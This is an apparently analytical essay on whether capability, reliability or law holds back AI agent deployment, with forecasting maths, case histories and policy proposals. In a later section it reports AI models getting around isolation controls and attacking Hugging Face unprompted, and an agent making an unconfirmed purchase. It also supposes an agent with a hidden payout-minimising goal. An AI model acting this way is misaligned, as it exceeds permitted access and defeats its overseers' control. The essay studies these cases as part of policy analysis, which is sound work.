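The four tests often give conflicting results. In Ecuador, 74% of companies offered formal training in 2017, the third-highest share in the world, which looks like an attempt to work around a skills shortage. Yet fewer than 5% called an inadequately educated workforce a major obstacle. Santos and Hani give the low rate of complaints more weight than the training, and conclude that Ecuador may have more important problems.

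A researcher can make that weighing explicit by asking how probable each sign would be under each diagnosis. Dividing one probability by the other gives a ratio, and multiplying the ratios gives the overall odds:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots$$

Suppose a researcher has no access to the bank's records and wants to know whether its employees review refunds because of the law or because of the agent's errors. The probabilities below are invented, and a researcher's own would also be partly guesses.

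| Sign | Probability if law is the limit | Probability if reliability is the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank lobbies for repeal | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Employees approve most refunds in seconds | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Its insurer charges far more for unchecked refunds | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| It reviews refunds in a country with no such rule | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

If both diagnoses seemed equally likely at the start, the odds that law is the limit are now 3 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.94 to 1, which is a probability of 48%. The four signs nearly cancel out, though three of them looked like strong evidence.

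The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If a bank limited only by law had a 20% chance of reviewing refunds abroad, perhaps because it uses one system everywhere, the probability would rise to 65%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent under each diagnosis. If one impatient manager is responsible for both the lobbying and the quick approvals, the researcher should count them as roughly one sign. Dropping the lobbying from the original calculation lowers the probability to 24%.

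When reasonable guesses give answers on both sides of 50%, the evidence does not settle the matter, and the researcher should look for a sign that would be likely under only one of the diagnoses. The best candidate here is the share of refunds that reviewers correct, broken down by type of request. This breakdown would show that reviewers correct 1% of routine refunds and 6% of harder ones, which means that law is the limit for routine refunds and reliability is currently the limit for harder ones. The signs conflicted because the researcher had treated both types of refund as a single job.

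## How a wrong diagnosis distorts forecasts

A researcher who knows why a bank still reviews its refunds can more easily forecast when the reviews will end, because capability, reliability and legal limits each ease in a different way.

A capability limit eases when a new model comes out. Companies in many countries can buy the new ability at about the same time, so the use of agents rises in bursts after releases. A reliability limit eases gradually, starting with jobs where mistakes do little harm. If an agent's error rate is 4% and halves every year, it can do a job that tolerates 1% after two years, one that tolerates 0.1% after 5.3 years and one that tolerates 0.01% after 8.6 years. Legal limits ease in steps, one place at a time, on dates that depend on politics. Better agents make no difference before the date comes, and politicians can cancel the change, as New York's governor, Kathy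 Hochul, did in February 2026 when she withdrew her proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City.

### The slowest limit sets the date

An agent can run unchecked only when none of the three limits stands in its way, so deployment waits for the slowest:

$$T=\max(T_C,\;T_R,\;T_L),\qquad T_R=\tau\log_2\frac{e}{e^*}$$

$T_C$, $T_R$ and $T_L$ are the numbers of years until capability, reliability and law stop being obstacles. *e* is the agent's error rate today, *e*\* is the highest acceptable error rate, and *τ* is the number of years the error rate takes to halve.

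Suppose an agent can already do a job but gets it wrong 4% of the time, and the company can accept only 0.1%. The error rate halves every year, and a law allowing unsupervised use takes effect in two years. The error rate has to fall by a factor of 40, which takes about 5.3 halvings, or 5.3 years. A forecaster who considers only the law will predict unsupervised deployment more than three years too early. When the law takes effect, the agent's error rate will still be 1%, ten times too high. If the error rate halves every six months instead, the agent reaches 0.1% in about 2.7 years, and the same forecast is about eight months too early. The law is the last obstacle to be removed only if the error rate halves in less than about four and a half months.

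The halving time matters a great deal here, and there are a few rough ways to estimate it.

| Evidence | Time for errors to halve | Time from 4% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's test cars, 2015–2020 | 13 months | 5.8 years |
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla | 6–9 months | 2.7–4 years |
| METR's curve for GPT-5 | 5 months | 2.2 years |

Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department show that test drivers took over once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 29,945 miles in 2020. The company decided which takeovers to count, so the trend is approximate. Andrej Karpathy, who led development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in a 2025 interview that his team had gained perhaps two or three "nines" in about five years. A nine is a tenfold fall in errors, such as from 10% to 1%, and he thinks each one takes the same amount of work. The last row assumes that time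 horizons double every four months and that the curve METR fitted still holds at very high success rates, which is mostly a guess. On all of these estimates, achieving reliability takes longer than the two years until the law changes.

Taking the slowest of three best guesses still tends to give too early a date. If capability, reliability and law each have an even chance of no longer being an obstacle by 2030, and the three are independent, the chance that none of them is an obstacle by then is one in eight. The formula also assumes that the waiting times overlap. If legislators start work on a two-year bill only once the agent is reliable, deployment in the example takes 7.3 years.

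### The case for capability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued since 2025 that capability is the main limit. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he blamed slow uptake in large companies on models' inability to learn on the job rather than on stodgy managers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, but models lost what they had learned about his preferences when each session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written instructions for the next one.

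An agent that makes the same mistake every week, however often someone corrects it, has a capability problem.

The strongest reply is that models may soon be able to learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in August 2025 that this might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought in late November 2026 that models lacked this ability. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

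Patel has changed his dates far more than his diagnosis. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so models will soon automate that research and their successors will gain the missing abilities. One objection is that companies would first have to collect millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the process but not stop it.

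Karpathy changed his diagnosis too, at least for programming. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern, and that fixing this would take about a decade. By February 2026 he had written, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder, he now thought the models' intelligence was well ahead of the surrounding tools, integrations and working practices.

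These statements don't necessarily conflict, because an employee has to learn and remember things that a coding agent may not need to. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) had already drawn this distinction in October, noting that very good coding agents existed but agents that could replace a person did not. The podcast host Robert Wiblin examined later evidence of acceleration and found it less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

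### The case for reliability and slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that has seen a failure like this has good reason to introduce the next tool slowly, even if it scores well in tests.

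Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed slow diffusion as "cope". He borrowed the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy quickly, so an AI with the same abilities would too. The AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy a model that had already worked well.

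This is a strong argument against the idea that organisations take decades to absorb anything new. But immigrants run into legal limits too. A surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she can practise independently, however skilled she is. Companies also know roughly what kinds of mistakes people make, but have much less experience of how agents fail.

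Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will do more than capability gains to determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

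In Kapoor and colleagues' diagnosis, reliability and law limit deployment together with other factors, such as the time a company needs to reorganise. This implies that deployment will grow slowly and that a better model would do little to speed it up. If they are right, a forecast based only on capability, reliability and law will be too early, even if it correctly predicts when each of the three will stop limiting deployment.

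### The case for law

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that regulation makes AI "already illegal" across most of the economy. He starts with a chart of American prices since 2000, which shows televisions and software becoming much cheaper while hospital care and university tuition became much more expensive. In his view, regulation shields the expensive sectors from technology, and these sectors take up a growing share of the economy as their prices rise and other prices fall.

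The chart is weaker evidence than it seems, because these prices would probably have risen even without regulation. Nursing and teaching need a lot of labour, and employers have to raise wages to compete with industries where productivity is growing, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Licensing laws also usually reserve only particular acts, such as prescribing a drug, so a hospital can still automate its billing. Automated eye screening was legally permitted but still did not become widely used after 2018.

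Andreessen's legal diagnosis works better for single tasks. Kapoor and colleagues, who disagree with him about much else, also cite bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as obstacles to progress. For tasks like these, a forecaster should follow bills and court cases. If forecasters applied the legal diagnosis to most of the economy, they would expect deregulation to bring a surge in deployment that might never come.

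### Driverless taxis by 2020

In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Waymo made deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 cars, but its fleet in mid-2026 was about 3,900, less than 5% of that.

These forecasts treated capability as the last obstacle. Karpathy recalls a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. One perfect ride shows that a car can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably, since even a car that fails on one trip in ten would usually give a perfect ride. Law was not the main reason for the delay either, since Arizona and Texas allowed driverless cars years before anyone ran a public service with them.

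A forecaster at the start of 2018 could have made a better estimate from public figures. Waymo's test drivers took over once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,596 miles in 2017, so the takeover rate was halving about every 11 months. RAND's figures implied that human driving led to one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. At that pace, Waymo's cars would go that far between takeovers by early 2025. Most takeovers don't prevent an injury, so this target is too strict and the true date should be somewhat earlier. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020 and in Los Angeles in November 2024.

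After the early forecasts failed, some people concluded that robotaxis would never work, but Waymo's growth has since proved them wrong. In New York the limit is now mainly the law, so falling crash rates are no longer a good guide to when a service will start there.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

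Demand for radiologists has risen even as regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for the field. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 places and that vacancy rates were at all-time highs. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Hinton was partly right about capability, since software can now match radiologists at finding some conditions. His main mistake was treating one task as the whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that work, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with 36% fewer radiologists, or keep them all and handle about 56% more. When scans become cheaper and faster, doctors tend to order more of them.

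The law also preserved radiologists' work in the United States, but it can't be the whole explanation. European hospitals still need radiologists, even though one product can legally report healthy chest X-rays there by itself. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

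If American programmes had followed his advice and stopped admitting trainees for five years, the country would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists. Replacing them would take years, because a radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school.

### From a benchmark to a date

Forecasters who extend a time-horizon chart to a working day or month risk repeating the mistake made with robotaxis. METR itself says an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

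Suppose horizons double every four months in every field. A tenfold gap then takes about 13 months to close, so a field where horizons are 100 times shorter than in software is more than two years behind. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon is about 300 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which takes another 2.8 years to close. A company in that field that needs 99% reliability would therefore wait about five years after the date on the chart, plus any delay from law or reorganisation. If horizons double every seven months, the wait is nearly nine years.

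The calculation is crude because the 99% figure is an extrapolation and the gap between fields may shrink. But it suggests that a forecast based on an accurate benchmark trend can still put deployment years too early.

### From slow adoption to weak models

Slow adoption by companies does not prove that models are weak. In December 2025 Patel reasoned that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that matched human knowledge workers. AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower, and he attributed the gap to models being nowhere near that capable.

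Unreliability and legal limits also reduce revenue. Suppose a company would have to pay a person $50 to do a job, or $45 to check an agent's work on it. The company would pay up to $50 for an agent that can run unchecked, but only up to $5 for one whose work a person has to check. If the law requires the check, even a flawless agent is worth only $5. An outsider who saw the low price might conclude that the agent was bad at the job.

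With these numbers, checking explains a tenfold gap in revenue, but Patel was describing a gap of about ten thousandfold. He was probably right that capability mattered most in 2025, but his own podcast is better evidence for it than the revenue figures. The models weren't good enough at picking clips, and the other explanations mostly don't apply, because no law requires a person to pick them, a bad clip does little harm, and Patel badly wanted the tools to work.

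### What a forecaster should publish

Forecasts about AI often give a date without naming the limit it depends on. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are about different events, and a bank could not use either to determine when it can stop reviewing an AI agent's refunds.

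A more useful forecast would name the limit it assumes, the next limit the forecaster expects, and the sign that would change the forecast. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts and emailing people for invoices. A fuller version might add:

- **Limit assumed:** capability, because agents can't yet complete a week-long project across many websites and email conversations.
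- **Next limit expected:** reliability, because the owner is responsible for the tax return and may have to pay penalties for mistakes.
- **Sign that would change the forecast:** by the end of 2027, agents complete some returns correctly in tests, but owners still go through every receipt.

If that sign appears, the forecaster should measure how often the agent gets a return wrong and how quickly that rate is falling, instead of using model releases to predict when owners will let it work unsupervised. If agents still can't complete a single return in repeated attempts, capability is still the limit and the forecast date should be later than 2028.

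## How a wrong diagnosis misdirects safety policy

A legislature that misjudges which limit is holding back deployment may repeal a protection it will find hard to restore, or put off creating one until agents are already in use, whereas a forecaster who makes the same mistake can correct the predicted date later.

| | Officials blame capability | Officials blame reliability | Officials blame law |
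|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability is the limit** | Correct | Regulators pay to test agents that can't do the job | Repeal brings no use and removes protection |
| **Reliability is the limit** | Preparation starts too late | Correct | Repeal brings little use now and removes protection needed later |
| **Law is the limit** | Preparation starts too late | Repeal releases agents suddenly | Correct |

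The mistakes in the top row do the least harm at first, because few companies will hand a job to an agent that can't do it.

### Repealing a rule that wasn't the obstacle

Suppose a state requires a clinician to approve every prescription renewal that an agent prepares. The agent gets 4% of renewals wrong, and clinics would accept 0.5%. Legislators blame the law for limiting deployment and repeal it, but clinics keep their reviewers because the error rate is still too high. If that rate halves every year, it reaches 0.5% after three years. Clinics then drop the reviews, leaving patients without a rule on which medicines need a doctor's approval. The 0.5% threshold may also be too high to protect patients, since clinics consider only their own losses.

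Congress considered a larger version of this mistake in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. If unreliability had held agents back for the first three of those years, the ban would have done little to increase their use during that period, yet it would have kept restricting the states for the other seven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposed the ban, as saying that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

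If companies are holding agents back because the agents make mistakes, the EU's postponement of its high-risk obligations will bring few extra agents into use, and the obligations may take effect only after the agents have improved. But the loss of protection may be smaller than it looks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act judges performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, which are poor proxies for how well an agent carries out a task.

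Legislators could pass the rule again, but by then companies would have dismissed their reviewers and would have a financial interest in opposing it. A repeal does less damage if liability remains, because a clinic that pays for harm to patients will demand a better agent. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Liability works less well when patients can't tell that an agent made the mistake.

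### Releasing capable agents all at once

The opposite mistake is to assume that agents are too unreliable to spread when only the law is stopping them. Suppose 1,000 clinics each renew 100 prescriptions a day, the agent now gets one in 1,000 wrong, and the law requires a person to review each renewal. The regulator sees no unsupervised agents, assumes they aren't ready, and sets up no system for reporting errors. Then the legislature repeals the rule and every clinic drops its reviews. The agent makes 100 bad renewals a day, or 9,000 if nobody notices a pattern for 90 days. If only 20 clinics had dropped their reviews at first, the agent would have made 180 bad renewals in that time.

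A court can have the same effect with less warning. In 2022 a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing its ban on unlicensed legal practice against Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train volunteers to give free advice on debt lawsuits. The judge held that the ban probably violated their freedom of speech. An appeals court set the order aside in 2025. Courts may treat software differently from human volunteers, but a similar ruling on AI advice could suddenly open a whole field to AI agents.

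Most repeals won't cause a surge like this. Automated eye screening spread slowly after the US authorised it because clinics needed cameras and a way to get paid. The danger is greatest where an agent already does the work and the law only requires a signature, as at the bank that must approve every refund. A regulator can estimate in advance how large a surge would be by asking companies how many tasks their agents already prepare for someone to sign.

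### Starting too late

Officials who think agents can't do a job have no reason to prepare for agents doing it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and points out that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

The EU's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the first obligations for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027, six years and eight months later. If a government started work on a similar law only when agents were ready for a job, agents could be doing that job for more than six years before the law applied.

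Rules written early may not fit the agents that are later deployed. The EU proposed the Act before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries and stable risks. Governments can reduce this problem by starting with what any later rule would need, such as technical staff and a channel for incident reports, and writing detailed requirements only after they have seen agents at work.

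### Whether research on reliability adds risk

If reliability limits deployment, making agents more reliable will lead people to use more of them unsupervised. Some researchers worry that this could do more harm than good.

The bank gets 300 harder refund requests a day. A review costs $3 and a wrong refund costs $60. Assuming reviewers catch 90% of errors, an agent with a 94% success rate makes 18 mistakes a day, the bank reviews its work, and about two mistakes reach customers. If researchers raise the success rate to 97%, reviewing costs more than it saves. The bank stops reviewing, and all nine of the agent's daily mistakes reach customers, five times as many as before, even though the agent makes half as many.

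This could still be a good outcome. The bank saves $900 a day on reviews and loses about $430 more to wrong refunds, so it could compensate everyone affected and still save money. The extra errors are a problem when they hurt people whom the bank doesn't have to compensate.

AI safety researchers have had this argument for years, mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a 2020 survey of research areas, Andrew Critch warned that work on making AI robust in unfamiliar conditions would mostly help companies roll out products faster. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), urged safety researchers to avoid work that also raises general capabilities.

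The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, accepted in 2023 that it had sped up AI somewhat. But he argued that if it had been withheld, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt once they found out. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Christiano underrated how much investment ChatGPT's success had attracted.

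In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic can best pull other companies towards safer practices if it leads the field, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade if the leading companies' practices are still inadequate, as he thinks they are.

The main reply is that companies release agents before they are reliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. Both were already in public use, so better reliability would have prevented harm without bringing a new product to market. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to do reliability research themselves. An academic who avoided it would therefore probably delay deployment very little, though for the same reason one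 who did it may not prevent many accidents.

Some reliability research also keeps people involved, because an agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can pass those cases to a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not be asking at the right moments.

A reliable agent can still have a bad goal. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment out of their study. A refund agent that had learned to minimise payouts could reject every valid claim above $100 on every run and still score perfectly on consistency. An erratic agent with the same goal would be easier to catch, because customers with identical claims would get different answers.

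Unreliability can also stop an agent from carrying out a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An attack like this takes many steps, and a less reliable agent would have been more likely to fail at one of them.

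The case for preventing accidents seems stronger for refunds and most office work, because agents are already in use there and someone usually pays for their mistakes. When agents can seriously harm outsiders, the arguments against it are stronger, and researchers should test what an agent is trying to do before helping it do that more consistently.

### What AI companies do with their own models

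Companies that develop AI also use agents internally, where the limits differ from those on agents offered to the public or used in ordinary businesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change experimental code and launch training runs.

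The required reliability is often lower inside these companies. A researcher can rerun a failed experiment or undo a bad edit, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time may be good enough to run unchecked on work like this, whereas the payment agent needed 99.9%. The law also demands less. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026, and Amodei's proposal from November goes further than any of them:

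| Law or proposal | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|
| US federal bill (AIREA) | Nothing enforceable until the company releases the system |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Unsettled |
| Amodei's proposal | A risk assessment at the start; the government could block the use |

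Kwon and Casper read the EU Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it develops and uses only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, but neither gives regulators an independent way to verify what companies report.

The public use of agents is a poor guide to how much autonomy they have inside AI companies. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its staff can use these models immediately for safety and security work, and after 14 days for research on more capable models. An outsider who looked only at Anthropic's products could conclude that progress had stalled.

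Staff may also underestimate the harm from a failure, because they count only the damage they can repair themselves. They could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, by rerunning a test.

Rules on public release barely affect any of this. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposed letting the government block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had proposed an evaluator without that power, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Amodei's November proposal would move the checks earlier by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could stop either.

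Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may be used to help improve future models. This would in effect create a legal limit on a use that now has hardly any. Anthropic is voluntarily testing the idea with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

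In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates what these waits would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

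These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The first row is also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

OpenAI's documents from the autumn also treat internal use as a separate risk. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company has also let four outside organisations, including METR, begin assessments on its premises, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All of this is voluntary, and a company under pressure from competitors could drop it.

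### When human sign-off helps

Outside the AI companies, the most common legal protection is requiring a person to approve what the agent does. This adds safety if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to spot a mistake and the authority to refuse, but often at least one of these is missing.

Even experts tend to follow a machine's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. A reviewer who judged the image before seeing the suggestion would probably catch more errors but save less time.

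Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, see a clear risk that people will approve AI suggestions without checking them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. If he is right, a sign-off that has become a formality can be worse than none, because it gives officials a reason to approve an agent they would otherwise reject.

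Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ask whether someone can monitor the agent and step in. Its usage records suggest that step-by-step approval already becomes rarer as work gets harder, with a person apparently involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, and most of its evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result. In medicine or law, a mistake may stay hidden until it does harm, which makes stepping in later a weaker substitute for approval.

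A narrower legal rule that required approval only for irreversible actions could keep most of the benefit. Only about one in 125 of the actions in Anthropic's records appeared irreversible, so reviewers would have far less to read and might read it properly. A series of reversible steps can still add up to serious harm, so the rule would also need cumulative limits, such as a daily cap on payments.

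A sign-off rule can also prevent legislators from getting the evidence they need to relax it. If the bank's employees approve each refund in two seconds, its records will contain hardly any corrections, however many mistakes the agent makes. Legislators may then trust the records and repeal the rule too early, or distrust them and have no grounds for ever repealing it.

The bank can solve this by planting errors. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. If reviewers correct 1% of refunds and catch a quarter of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 4%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

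Even careful reviews don't show what happens once the reviews stop. For example, customers may learn to trick an agent that nobody is watching. To find out, a regulator could exempt a random 1% of small refunds from approval, have auditors check them afterwards, and require the bank to compensate anyone who loses money.

### Measures that hold under every diagnosis

Because the diagnosis will often be uncertain, governments need measures that are useful whichever limit applies. Incident reporting is the simplest. It costs little while agents can't do much, it shows how unreliable they are once companies start using them, and it is already running if a court strikes down a rule.

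Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact doesn't control the risks of autonomous AI. No single company in the supply chain sees the whole problem, so reports have to reach both the shop that knows its agent paid a wrong refund and the developer that knows the model's weaknesses. California's reporting rule covers only the most serious incidents, so it wouldn't apply to the wrong refund.

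Companies may also hide their mistakes. US aviation has reduced this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA and waiving penalties for many unintentional violations. The same protection might work for companies that deploy agents, but it would have to leave victims free to sue. Regulators also need to know how many tasks each agent completes, because otherwise the most widely used agent will look like the most dangerous.

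Granting permission in stages limits the damage from a sudden release. A regulator could let an agent do 300 tasks alone, then 3,000, then 30,000, moving it up only after a stage with no failures. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, so the agent should have fewer than about 30 failures in the next 3,000. The same limit applies to the 30,000-task stage. Doubling the number of tasks at each stage would lower the limit to about six failures, but the agent would need seven steps instead of two to reach 30,000 tasks. If capability or reliability still limits deployment, companies won't apply for many permits and the scheme costs little.

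Staged deployment delays benefits, which matters if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Each new model may also have to repeat the stages, though for small updates, going back one stage would be a reasonable compromise. Stages will usually miss failures that happen once in a million tasks, so the agent still needs hard limits on what it can spend or delete.

A law can also tie its requirements to measured reliability. It could drop the required approval for a type of task once auditors found the failure rate low enough, and restore it if the rate rose. California's freeway ban on Waymo already works somewhat like this. Such a rule would have no effect while agents weren't good enough and would relax as they improved, so deploying capable agents would not require a repeal.

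Companies would have an incentive to make an agent's record look better, for example by passing hard cases to people, so the law would have to define the type of task in advance. Measuring performance would also take expertise, which Gardhouse and colleagues find governments struggle to pay for. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could help, but they would need to be independent of the companies they assess.

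Failure rates are also weak evidence of an agent's goals. A threshold for public tasks would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, so safety requirements for such a model must apply from the start of internal use, whatever its success rate.
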